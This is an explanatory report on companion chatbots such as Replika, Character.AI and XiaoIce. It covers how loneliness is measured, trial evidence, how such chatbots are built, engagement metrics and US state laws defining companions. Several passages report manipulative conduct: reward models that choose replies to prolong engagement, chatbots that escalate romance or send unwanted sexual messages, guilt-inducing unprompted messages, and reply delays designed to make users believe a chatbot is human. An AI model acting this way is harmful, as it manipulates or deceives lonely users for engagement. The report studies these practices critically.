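# Companion chatbots as a response to loneliness: what they are and how they differ from ordinary chat tools

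## Loneliness, social support and how they are measured

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots that companies sell as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Like ChatGPT, they run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model generates each reply from the conversation so far instead of following a script, so it can respond to nearly anything a user types.

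Much of the interest in companion chatbots comes from the claim that they reduce loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that Replika's chief executive and her investors all suggested in an interview that people use the app because they are lonely, and that it makes them less so. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what loneliness is, and on how and when researchers ask about it.

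### A gap between wanted and actual connection

Most researchers work from a definition by the psychologists Daniel Perlman and Letitia Anne Peplau. Their encyclopedia article *Loneliness* (1998) describes loneliness as the unpleasant experience of having relationships that fall significantly short, in number or quality, of what a person needs or wants. On their account, a single man who longs to be married will feel lonely, while a neighbour with the same daily life and no wish to marry may not. Some theorists trace these wants to basic human needs that everyone shares, and others to each person's expectations.

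If loneliness is the gap between the connection a person wants and the connection they feel they have, they can become less lonely either by gaining connection or by wanting less of it. Since the person's own judgement determines the size of the gap, the definition doesn't plainly rule out filling it with a chatbot. By this definition, a user becomes less lonely if they count an evening's chat as the connection they were missing. They also become less lonely if they give up on people, though that is harder to call a success.

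Social isolation means having few relationships or rarely seeing anyone, whatever one feels about it. *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), the report of a commission set up by the World Health Organization (WHO), notes that some people feel lonely in a crowd because nobody around them understands them, while others live alone and like it. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a British study of around 4,500 people who were lonely, isolated or both. Only about 9% were both, and most were lonely with no obvious lack of contact.

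A chatbot doesn't add people to a user's social circle, so it can affect isolation only indirectly, by leading the user to see other people more or less often. This matters because both loneliness and isolation carry health risks. WHO links loneliness to 871,000 deaths a year and warns that isolation can harm even people who don't mind it.

Loneliness also varies in how long it lasts. Nearly everyone feels it after a breakup, a bereavement or a move to a new town, and it usually fades. When it doesn't, researchers call it chronic loneliness. Perlman and Peplau distinguish long-lasting ("trait") loneliness from short-lived ("state") loneliness, and report that people with trait loneliness are more likely to lack social skills and to blame their loneliness on something unchangeable in their own personality. Chatbot experiments use "state loneliness" more narrowly, to mean how lonely a person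 feels when asked.

In 1973 the sociologist Robert Weiss distinguished emotional loneliness from social loneliness. Emotional loneliness comes from the lack of an intimate attachment, such as a spouse or a close friend, and is typically brought on by widowhood or divorce. Social loneliness comes from the lack of a wider circle, and follows the loss of a job or exclusion by one's peers. Emotional loneliness is generally more painful. A program that plays a devoted partner is plainly aimed at emotional loneliness, but it is much less clear how it could stand in for a circle of colleagues and neighbours.

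### What other people provide

Social support is the help and company people get from others. WHO lists practical help, emotional support and information as forms of it, and company is another. Practical help might be a friend coming out when the car breaks down, while emotional support is having someone to talk to when sad. Information might be a neighbour's advice on which doctor to see, and company might be a cousin coming along to the cinema.

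A text conversation could plausibly supply emotional support and information, since people deliver both largely in words. It could also supply a limited kind of company, by giving the user someone, or something, to talk to at any hour. It cannot give practical help such as towing a car. WHO adds that knowing someone would help can be a comfort, and a chatbot's constant availability may bring a little of that, though only for troubles that talking can ease. The commission also counts the support a person gives, not only what they receive. A chatbot has no troubles of its own, so a user can at most pretend to support it, for the user's own benefit.

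Another question is whether a program's words of comfort comfort people. De Freitas and colleagues emphasize "feeling heard", the sense that one's words were received with attention, understanding and respect. They note that when people disclose a social rejection to another person, feeling heard is associated with reduced loneliness. Researchers can test whether a program that cannot feel concern can produce the same sense, because feeling heard, like loneliness, is self-reported.

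### How researchers measure loneliness

The standard measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which Daniel Russell and his associates published in 1978. The full version has 20 items. Early versions used statements such as "I have nobody to talk to". In later versions, respondents say how often they feel a certain way, and each answer scores from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. There are also eight-item and three-item versions. England's official *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026), from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), uses the three-item version. Interviewees say how often they feel that they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Each answer scores 1 ("hardly ever or never"), 2 ("some of the time") or 3 ("often"), so totals run from 3 to 9. DCMS counts 8 or 9 as high loneliness, which requires answering "often" to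 at least two of the three questions.

None of those three questions contains the word "lonely". Other surveys ask people directly whether they are lonely, and the two methods don't always agree. Perlman and Peplau describe an early review in which only 3 of 28 studies using the UCLA scale found a difference between the sexes, and in those 3 men tended to be lonelier. But when interviewers in 18 countries asked directly, women were more likely than men to say they were lonely in every country. The most likely reason is that loneliness carries more stigma for men. In one experiment, students who read a description of a lonely person judged that person better adjusted when the description was of a woman. A single direct question therefore measures both loneliness and the willingness to admit it.

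The timing of a loneliness measure causes more trouble than its wording. If someone who feels wretched at nine in the evening talks to a chatbot for fifteen minutes, their loneliness rating on a scale from 0 to 100 may well fall a long way. Three weeks later, the same person may score exactly what they did before on the UCLA scale. These results are compatible because the evening rating reflects mood, which almost any company can lift, while the UCLA scale reflects a standing view of one's relationships, which fifteen minutes of conversation doesn't change.

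Some of the evening's drop may also have causes other than the chat. People look for comfort when they feel worst, and those moments tend to pass on their own. Participants who have just tried a product in a study about loneliness may guess which answer the researchers hope for. The two measures could even move in opposite directions if each chat brings relief but the hours spent chatting crowd out friends, so that loneliness rises over the months. Researchers call this loss of human contact "displacement".

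### How common loneliness is

The same sensitivity to wording and time frame explains why published figures differ so much. The WHO commission reported that about one person in six felt lonely between 2014 and 2023. The rate was highest among people aged 13 to 29, at 17–21%, and was about 24% in low-income countries compared with 11% in rich ones. In 2025, the Gallup World Poll questioned around 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of about 140 countries. Roser reports in *Many people feel lonely, especially in poorer countries* that 23% had experienced loneliness during a lot of the previous day. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked about a longer period for *Social Connections and Loneliness in OECD Countries* (2025) and found a much smaller share.

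| Source | What counts as lonely | Who | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Feeling lonely, 2014–2023 | World | About 1 in 6 |
| Roser | Lonely during a lot of yesterday | Adults in about 140 countries, 2025 | 23% |
| OECD | Lonely most or all of the past four weeks | 23 OECD countries | 6% |
| DCMS | Lonely often or always | England, 16 and over | 7% |
| DCMS | 8 or 9 on the three indirect questions | England, 16 and over | 9% |

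Gallup's data also show less loneliness in rich countries, but this explains only part of the gap between its figures and the OECD's. In countries with income per head above $40,000, an average of 16% of people felt lonely for much of the previous day, more than double the OECD's 6%. The rest of the gap is probably due to the questions, since far more people feel lonely for much of a day than for much of a month.

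Writing on companion chatbots often cites higher estimates of loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, cite American estimates that 30% to 60% of the population is chronically lonely. Compared with the official surveys, these estimates seem to rely on a loose cut-off. The share of adults in rich countries who are persistently lonely is probably under a tenth, which is still a great many people. WHO says that experts disagree about whether loneliness is growing, and the share of people in England who are lonely often or always was 7% in both of the last two years.

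### Trials, control groups and effect sizes

To find out whether a programme reduces loneliness, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. A randomised controlled trial addresses this by randomly assigning participants either to the programme or to a control group, which receives nothing or something else, so that the two groups differ at the start only by chance. Without random assignment, people who sign up for a programme may differ from those who don't. For instance, they may already be becoming less lonely.

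Suppose that 100 lonely people enter such a trial. Fifty join a weekly group and fifty go on a waiting list, and both halves start with an average of 50 on the 20-item UCLA scale. Two months later the group members average 44 and the people on the waiting list 48. The members improved by 6 points, but people on the waiting list improved by 2 without the programme, so its effect is 4 points. To compare this with trials that used other questionnaires, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If that is 10 points, the effect size is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, written as −0.4 because loneliness fell. Without a control group, researchers would have reported 0.6. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

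An effect size is also hard to interpret without knowing what the control group did, because it is easier to show a benefit over a waiting list than over an hour of some other pleasant activity.

### What existing programmes achieve

The largest recent pooling of such results is *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies). Across 122 randomised trials, programmes to reduce loneliness had an average effect of −0.50, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of plausible values given the data) from −0.60 to −0.39. On the scale in the example above, that would be 5 points out of a possible 60. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant ends up less lonely than about 69% of the control group. Psychological programmes had the largest effects, while training in social skills, efforts to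 widen people's networks and direct social support had small to moderate effects. In the 72 studies that followed people for one to six months after the programmes ended, the benefit stayed about the same size.

That last result sets a demanding standard for chatbots, because it concerns loneliness months after the programme ended. The −0.50 estimate is uncertain, though, since the meta-analysis rated confidence in its own estimates as low or very low, and other pooled estimates are smaller. *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a 2026 review, cites one estimate of −0.25 for trials of group programmes and another of −0.47 overall, and concludes that no type of programme is best for everyone. It also cites an estimate of −1.11, but from studies so different from one another that a new study could find almost anything from a large benefit to a large harm.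 A reasonable benchmark for chatbots is a reduction in loneliness of a quarter to half a standard deviation, lasting some months.

Studies without random assignment are a poor guide to that figure, because they can overstate or understate it. *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi, Chen and colleagues, 2011) found larger effects in simple before-and-after studies than in randomised trials, as the waiting list in the example would suggest. In the 2025 meta-analysis, the before-and-after studies gave a smaller effect (−0.38) than the randomised trials.

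There is still little good evidence on whether technology reduces loneliness. In *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness*, Meier, Buchtova and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to August 2024 and screened 1,089 records. They found seven randomised trials that met their criteria, with 580 participants in total.

De Freitas and colleagues describe what may be the human programme most similar to a companion chatbot. Trained callers telephoned people for about ten minutes at a time, two to five times a week depending on each person's preference. The callers offered only empathetic conversation, and after four weeks the people they called were less lonely.

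## How a companion chatbot is built

For each reply, a language model takes in a block of text and predicts how the text continues. It keeps nothing afterwards, unlike the callers in that telephone programme, who could remember what a person had told them from one call to the next. A companion's character, its information about the user and its unprompted messages all come from software around the model, which controls what text the model receives and when.

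The companies behind Replika and Character.AI don't publish their chatbot software, but De Freitas and colleagues described the companion they built for their loneliness experiments. They designed this companion, called Jessie, to resemble the commercial apps. It is probably simpler than those apps, but it shows how most of their features can work.

### From ELIZA to Character.AI

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum presented ELIZA in 1966. It followed hand-written rules, many of which turned a user's statement back into a question, and it did not learn from its users. Cleverbot, which went online in 2008, learns from its users in a crude way, by answering with combinations of what earlier users have typed. De Freitas and colleagues put its total number of conversations at more than 150 million.

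Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes its main purpose as forming long-term emotional connections with users. The team gave it a fixed personality, a profile of each user, and software that looked for moments to change the subject or offer comfort. XiaoIce took most of its replies from a database of stored messages. By 2018 it had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages, and about 70% of its replies came from its own past conversations. A neural network composed new replies on topics the database didn't cover.

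Replika, released in 2017, gave each user a private companion whose name, looks and role they could choose. Character.AI, from a company founded in 2021, offered a huge number of characters, many of them written by users. Large language models made this easier because a new character can be created from a written description and no longer needs its own store of replies.

### The persona prompt

That description is the persona prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. The first version of Jessie's prompt introduced an AI companion who was "creative, interesting, very talkative" and could chat for hours. After pilot tests, the researchers rewrote it to make Jessie caring and friendly but less enthusiastic.

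The same model can power very different chatbots. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues used GPT-4 for three: the companion Jessie, a formal assistant that helped with any topic but offered no emotional responses, and a chatbot that handled only grammar, unit conversion and simple arithmetic. They changed the screen as well as the prompt. People waiting for a reply from Jessie saw "Jessie is writing...", while the others saw a notice that the system was processing their request.

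XiaoIce's makers had to work harder to give it a consistent character, because reply generators of the time learned from many speakers at once, and a bot might give its age as 16 and, a moment later, as 18. Zhou and colleagues wrote a profile with an age, interests and a personality, fed it into the generator for each word it produced, and deleted stored replies that didn't fit. To choose the character, they went through the conversations of millions of people, marked as "desired" the people who didn't swear, bully or make inappropriate requests, and found that most of these were young women. So they made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who is sympathetic and affectionate and has a sense of humour.

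### Persistent memory

The simplest way to give a model a memory is to resend the conversation with each new message. The first version of Jessie did this with the last 40 messages, which is plenty for a fifteen-minute chat but not for a friendship. If a user has written 1,000 messages of 15 words each, the app would have to resend those 15,000 words, plus the chatbot's own messages, before every reply.

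For a week-long experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had the app keep notes instead. After every 10 messages from the user, it sent GPT-4 a separate request to summarize what those messages revealed about the person and merge this with any earlier notes. GPT-4 had to keep the notes to 200 words, cutting the least relevant details if necessary. The app saved the notes and included them with the recent messages in the prompts for later replies.

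Jessie's software can fit all two hundred words of its notes into every request, so it never has to search them. An app that stores more has to search, typically by comparing the new message with everything on file and inserting only the closest matches. A message about work, for example, brings up the note on the user's boss but not the one on the cat. With either method, a fact left out of the request has no effect on the reply.

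Systems also differ in what they store as facts about the user. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve open-source companions and assistants. GAIA, an assistant, stores what the user has said but not its own claims, so that its guesses don't become facts about the user. Miru, a companion, stores impressions that the model forms of the user, including emotional triggers and how close the two have become. The user never confirms these impressions, and a wrong one can affect replies for a long time. The difference between companions and assistants isn't strict, since N.E.K.O, another companion, records the user's corrections.

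Several of the systems keep deleted or replaced memories in storage, either for a time or indefinitely. Ombre Brain, a memory component that developers can add to a companion, scores each memory for importance and emotion and gradually archives those with low scores. The companion may therefore keep using a memory of a painful evening because it was intense, while a small detail the user wanted it to remember is archived.

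### One message, two chatbots

Suppose that on Monday evening a user called Sam mentions a job interview the next day and is dreading the presentation. On Tuesday Sam types "I had the interview today". The table shows invented examples of the text the model would receive in a plain assistant without memory and in a companion on Jessie's design.

| Part of the text | Plain assistant | Companion |
|---|---|---|
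| Standing instructions | You are a helpful assistant. Answer clearly and briefly. | You are Jessie, Sam's companion. You are caring and friendly. |
| Saved notes | None | Sam works as a nurse. Has an interview at the city hospital on Tuesday and dreads the presentation. Sister Ana helped with practice. |
| Recent messages | None | The last few messages, if the app carries them over from Monday |
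| New message | I had the interview today | I had the interview today |

The assistant's model has to continue a text with no information about which interview it was, or whether Sam was the one asking the questions. A sensible continuation is general, perhaps a hope that it went well and an offer to draft a thank-you email. The companion's model continues a text that already includes a hospital, a dreaded presentation and a friend called Jessie, so a question about the presentation is very likely to come next. The model itself is the same on both days. Any feeling Sam has that Jessie has had the interview in mind since Monday comes entirely from about two dozen words of notes.

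The app updates those notes after every tenth message. If Sam sent 14 messages on Monday and mentioned the interview in the sixth, the summary would include it. If Sam mentioned it in the twelfth, the app would not have summarized it yet, and Jessie might reply on Tuesday knowing no more about the interview than the assistant does. Months later, the 200-word limit can also push the interview out of the notes, if the model has to choose between it and Sam's divorce.

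### Messages the user did not ask for

Sam answers that the presentation went badly, then puts the phone down. A language model does nothing until software sends it text, so it can't respond to silence on its own. Jessie's app therefore runs a timer. After two minutes without a message, it sends the model an instruction that Sam never sees, telling it that the user has gone quiet and that it should check in, either by asking whether they are still there or by asking about the topic. The chatbot's message looks like concern, though the timer would trigger it even if Sam had only gone to make tea.

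Commercial companions also start conversations, with messages such as "Are you mad at me?", an example from De Freitas and colleagues. XiaoIce took the initiative within conversations too. When a user gave flat answers such as "OK" or "I see", it picked a new topic based on relevance, popularity, the user's interests and how often other users had taken it up. Zhou and colleagues tested this feature in a month-long A/B test, in which some users get a feature and others don't, and found that it lengthened the average conversation by half a turn. Very gloomy messages instead triggered a 33-day programme of comfort, which was set off in more than 50 million sessions.

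### Friend, partner, face and voice

Many apps also let the user choose the chatbot's role. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replika's users choose an avatar, a name and a type of relationship, such as friend or romantic partner. In a system like Jessie's, a single line of the persona prompt could set the relationship type. Changing "friend" to "partner" in that line would probably add an endearment to the chatbot's reply to Sam's bad news, and perhaps a promise to make the evening better.

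Chen and Hiniker (2026) note in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* that the companion app Kindroid lets users set up several characters at once. This is an attempt to provide the wider social circle whose absence Weiss called social loneliness, though all the characters run on one company's servers.

An avatar changes what the user sees but may not change the chatbot's text. The same is largely true of voice, because software turns the user's speech into text, the model answers in text, and other software reads the answer aloud. Replika offers voice calls and can project the avatar into the user's room through a phone camera. In 2017 XiaoIce gained a mode in which both sides could talk at the same time, as on a telephone, and its makers credit this with much longer sessions.

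Reply speed also matters. Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) deliberately slowed the app's replies and found that one extra second shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. Jessie's makers, however, made longer replies take longer to arrive, as if someone were typing them, because they wanted participants to believe that Jessie was human.

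### Romance and role-play

About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with it, according to a 2022 estimate that De Freitas and colleagues cite. How far a chatbot goes along with romance depends on its training text, its prompt and its filters.

Training comes first. Irvine and colleagues started from GPT-J, an openly available language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature after finding that ordinary conversation data led to bland replies. A model trained on a lot of fiction will readily continue a scene that a user sets, including love scenes.

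Filters then limit what the model receives or what the user sees. Jessie ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the researchers feared that explicit language would get their account banned. Their app therefore checked messages with OpenAI's moderation tool and replaced any it flagged with the label "Harmful content", so the model had to answer without receiving what the person had written. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, covers commercial practice between July and September 2025. Character.AI told the regulator that it warned users with a pop-up when it filtered a reply. Chai passed inappropriate messages to a separate model trained to point out that they were inappropriate.

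Sometimes the chatbot starts the romance. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had had romantic relationships with companion chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25, and found that some chatbots escalated the relationship without being asked, even sending unwanted sexual messages.

### What the makers measure

Companies can't see whether a user is less lonely, but they can count messages. XiaoIce's team adopted "conversation-turns per session" (CPS), the average number of turns in a conversation:

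CPS = total turns in all sessions ÷ number of sessions

Conversation turns per session (CPS) is an average, so three sessions of 4, 6 and 50 turns give a CPS of 20 even though two of them were short. To stop designers from gaming the measure, for example with bland questions that force one more reply, Zhou and colleagues averaged it over one to six months. XiaoIce's CPS rose from 5 for the first version in 2014 to 23 in 2016, and stayed there while its reported number of users grew from 150 million to 660 million. In the team's own study, conversations between people averaged 9 turns.

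The team presented the comparison with human conversation as a success, but it is hard to interpret because people stop talking when one of them has to leave or gets tired, which never happens to a chatbot. The longest text conversation on record with XiaoIce ran to 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours. The team limited sessions to 30 minutes to protect users' health.

Chai Research uses nearly the same measure under the name "mean conversation length", and it built a system to raise it. Irvine and colleagues trained a second, smaller model, called a reward model, on conversations from the app. For any reply r, it estimates the probability that the reply was engaging, given the conversation so far:

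R(r) = P(engaging | r, conversation so far)

Users' behaviour determined which replies counted as engaging, so nobody had to judge them by hand. In the basic version, a reply counted if the user wrote back at least once or twice more. In another version, it counted if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. When a user writes, the chatbot drafts four answers, the reward model scores them, and the app sends the highest-scoring one. For Sam's message, a draft that ends in a question about the presentation would probably score higher than one that says "Well done for getting through it", because people tend to answer questions.

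In a thirty-day A/B test, the researchers gave each group of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models or with none. The table shows the change relative to the group without a reward model. "Retention" is the share of users who were active thirty days after their first conversation.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
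| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A 30% rise in retention means that if 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, 13 were. With more training data, the longest-running version of the idea raised conversation length by about half, and the paper's highest figure is 70%. The model with the largest gain in conversation length had the smallest gain in retention. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a hint of the same pattern for Microsoft's Zo chatbot, where users with the longest sessions came back for fewer of them, though this is only a correlation. In a test on the social network Weibo, XiaoIce's new module for reading users' moods left conversation turns per session (CPS) about the same, while active users there rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

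Neither number measures loneliness. If Jessie persuades Sam to ring Ana about the interview, the conversation ends early and CPS falls. People rarely return to company they dislike, though, so retention probably partly reflects whether users value the chatbot. There is little evidence linking either number directly to loneliness. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who sent more messages had slightly larger falls in loneliness, but ten extra messages were associated with less than one extra point of reduction on a 100-point scale. Feeling better may also have led people to send more messages.

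### Who pays, and how many people use them

Most companion apps let people chat for free and charge for extras. Sacra's *Character.AI*, a profile for investors, reports that the company's $9.99 monthly subscription buys faster replies, priority at busy times and voice calls with the characters. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie (Xingye in China), reported in a December 2025 filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange that its consumer products earn money from subscriptions, virtual items and advertising.

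The filing also helps explain why companies would charge for memory. Running the models made up more than 90% of MiniMax's cost of sales, and in 2023 that cost exceeded its revenue. Every stored word that an app resends adds to the cost, as does every hour a free user spends chatting. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore has more reason to want a customer who stays for a year than one who chats heavily and soon leaves. A company that relies on advertising benefits more directly from time spent on the app.

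User figures need some care, because companies count in different ways:

- **Replika** had more than 30 million users by August 2024, according to Manoli and colleagues, but De Freitas and colleagues give 2.5 million active ones. The first figure probably includes everyone who ever signed up.
- **Character.AI** had 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 80 minutes a day on it. Both numbers come from its chief executive, in The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. The company has since restricted open-ended chat, so they may be out of date.
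- **MiniMax** averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025 and had about 1.8 million paying ones. These totals cover all its consumer products, including a video generator.
- **XiaoIce** reported 660 million "active" users in 2018, by which its makers meant subscribed ones. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), published earlier that year, says only that it had more than 100 million unique users.

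In 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17. It found that 8% had ever used a companion app, or about 200,000 children if the sample is representative, and half as many had used one in the past four weeks. In the same survey, 79% had used a companion or an assistant, so most of them had used only assistants, which some people also turn to for company.

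### Companions that act between conversations

In the designs above, little happens while the user is away, but that has begun to change. Nika AI's companions write a journal entry after any conversation of more than fifty exchanges, recounting it and describing their supposed feelings about it. The newest companions go further by using techniques from AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search or email.

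The central device is a timer, which developers call a heartbeat, that runs the model every so often even if the user has sent nothing. At four on Tuesday afternoon, for example, the timer might run the model with its notes about Sam's interview, and the companion could then send "How did it go?" before Sam has opened the app. Feng and colleagues found the same device in assistants, but developers used it differently. During a quiet afternoon, the assistant Sentient merges duplicate records about the user and resolves contradictions between them. The companion pulse has the model select whether to explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if the model selects rest, the software saves a short note about the afternoon and adds it to later prompts, so the companion can mention what it did that day.

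The researchers read the code without running it and could not examine commercial products, so these are features that developers have built, not necessarily ones that most users encounter. They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom regarded theirs as a romantic partner. Six had never programmed before. One had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion looked up the school's website, and she was very moved. She knew she had programmed the wake-up, but she described the search as "something he decided at that moment". Understanding the mechanism didn't spoil the effect for her, which counts against the suggestion that lonely users are simply confused about what they are talking to.

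Some companions that can start conversations use ordinary code to limit when they do. Sentient holds messages back during quiet hours, and N.E.K.O makes no contact for a while after the user says goodbye. Others rely only on instructions in the prompt, which the model may not follow. For example, a companion add-on called dylan-heartbeat sends whatever the model writes straight to the user's phone unless the model produces a set marker that means "do nothing".

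Developers also differ in how their software handles a refusal. When a user turns down one of N.E.K.O's games, the software waits longer before the next invitation. Miru stores the user's reactions to earlier messages in its record of the relationship, which can affect later replies. Feng and colleagues found no code that would show that record to the user.

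## Are companions a separate kind of chatbot?

Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built their companions on general-purpose models, the kind behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. If people who have never programmed can do this, "companion chatbot" may not name a kind of product.

Companions can be seen as a separate kind of chatbot because they differ from assistants in purpose, marketing and design. Another view is that companionship is something people do with a chatbot, and that any fluent chatbot will serve. The choice between these views affects how widely the evidence on loneliness applies. Researchers who take the first view can study only users of Replika and Character.AI, but those who take the second also need to study people who confide in ChatGPT, since a trial of a companion app may miss most of the people concerned.

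The evidence suggests that companions are only partly a separate kind of chatbot. Companies build and sell companion apps differently from general-purpose assistants, and most users treat them differently. But most people who turn to AI for company seem to use a general-purpose assistant.

### The case for a distinct product

Companies market companions and general-purpose chatbots differently. Replika's app-store listing, which De Freitas and colleagues quote, promises that the chatbot will make users "feel HEARD" because it "genuinely cares" about them. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a tool and, as Manoli and colleagues note, warns against relying on it emotionally. People therefore open the two apps with different expectations, and someone looking for a friend will probably start talking to the chatbot as if it were one.

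The default settings differ as well. Feng and colleagues found that developers of companions and assistants use the same memory and timer features differently. Companion developers more often treat the relationship itself as reason enough for the chatbot to send a message. A determined user can change an assistant's settings, but most people presumably keep the defaults.

There is also a practical reason to treat companions as a separate category. If every fluent chatbot counted as a companion, a rule about companions would also apply to chatbots used for homework help. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, he feared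 that such broad restrictions on conversational AI might amount to a total ban for minors.

### The case for a use

One argument against treating companions as a separate kind of chatbot is that the same model can act as a caring companion or a formal assistant, depending mainly on its instructions. Anyone can type a companion's instructions into ChatGPT, and many people don't need to, because an assistant usually responds kindly to bad news anyway.

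People usually make friends without looking for one, as when a colleague or a hairdresser becomes a friend after months of talk about other things. The same can happen with a chatbot. Manoli and colleagues interviewed a 37-year-old man who first asked ChatGPT for general medical advice when doctors diagnosed his son with a chronic condition, and who in time came to confide in it. This route may suit lonely people especially well, because loneliness carries a stigma and downloading Replika comes closer to admitting it than opening ChatGPT does.

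Companies are also making ordinary chat tools more like companions. According to the California committee's analysis, xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, launched sexually explicit companions on its platform, and OpenAI announced plans in 2025 to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The models themselves have become friendlier. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning conduct that invites a bond, such as showing emotion or professing to care. The scores rose by almost a point a year.

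Defenders of the product view can accept all this and reply that a possible use may not be a typical one. People sometimes sleep in their cars, but they don't call a car a bedroom. Surveys can measure how often people use assistants for company. Whether that use makes an assistant a companion depends on whether companions are defined by their purpose or by their capabilities, and published definitions differ on this.

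### Purpose or capability: the research definitions

De Freitas and colleagues define AI companions by purpose, as applications that companies design to give consumers "synthetic interaction partners" for emotional interactions such as friendship and romance. They distinguish these from customer-service agents, educational tutors, voice assistants such as Siri, and ChatGPT.

Feng and colleagues also define companions by purpose, but they allow that purpose to come from the user. They see companions and assistants as overlapping in use and increasingly running on the same software, so they distinguish a companion by "its relational purpose and the configurations that serve it". By this definition, a person who gives Claude a name, a character and a memory in order to have a partner has made a companion, regardless of what Anthropic, Claude's developer, intended. To sort software projects,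 Feng and colleagues relied on the developers' documentation and default instructions. They set aside one project, Letta Code, as a boundary case because its documentation offers it as both a companion and an assistant.

A third definition is based on capability. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adopts an older definition of a companion as a robot or conversational agent with enough intelligence, autonomy and social skill to establish and maintain long-term relationships with users. This was hard to meet when few programs could keep up a conversation, but a modern assistant with persistent memory arguably meets it even if nobody intended a relationship.

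### How American states define a companion

Lawmakers have had to choose between the same options. New York's law of 2025 relies on purpose. According to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an "AI companion" is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing three things:

- keeping information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation and encourage further use;
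- asking emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user;
- keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

A chatbot has to do all three. The law also excludes customer-service systems, a business's internal tools, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance.

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, defines companion chatbots by what they can do. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers any AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls this definition slightly broader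 than New York's because it doesn't require a stored history or unprompted messages.

The California law excludes three kinds of bot. The first is bots used "only" for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. The second is video-game characters that can't discuss anything beyond the game or subjects such as mental health. The third is stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, excluded only customer-service bots. Legislators evidently came to worry about covering work tools by accident, but they kept the broad definition and added exceptions.

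Other states have followed, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve with such laws by mid-2026. Most of the laws exempt systems whose primary purpose isn't companionship, and several, like New York's, cover only systems that ask unprompted personal questions. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that Washington's definition is similar to California's. But Washington also excludes "general virtual assistants", according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). If that phrase covers ChatGPT, two states with nearly the same definition treat the most popular chatbot in opposite ways, though it may cover only assistants like Siri. The Washington and Oregon laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

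Some lawmakers have started to restrict companion features in chatbots generally instead of treating companions as a separate category. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) is a bill that would limit what chatbots can do with minors. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes nearly every chatbot now on sale. The bill would prohibit companies from offering minors features typical of companions, including claims to feel human emotions, suggestions of a personal relationship, unprompted questions about feelings, and the use of personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier.

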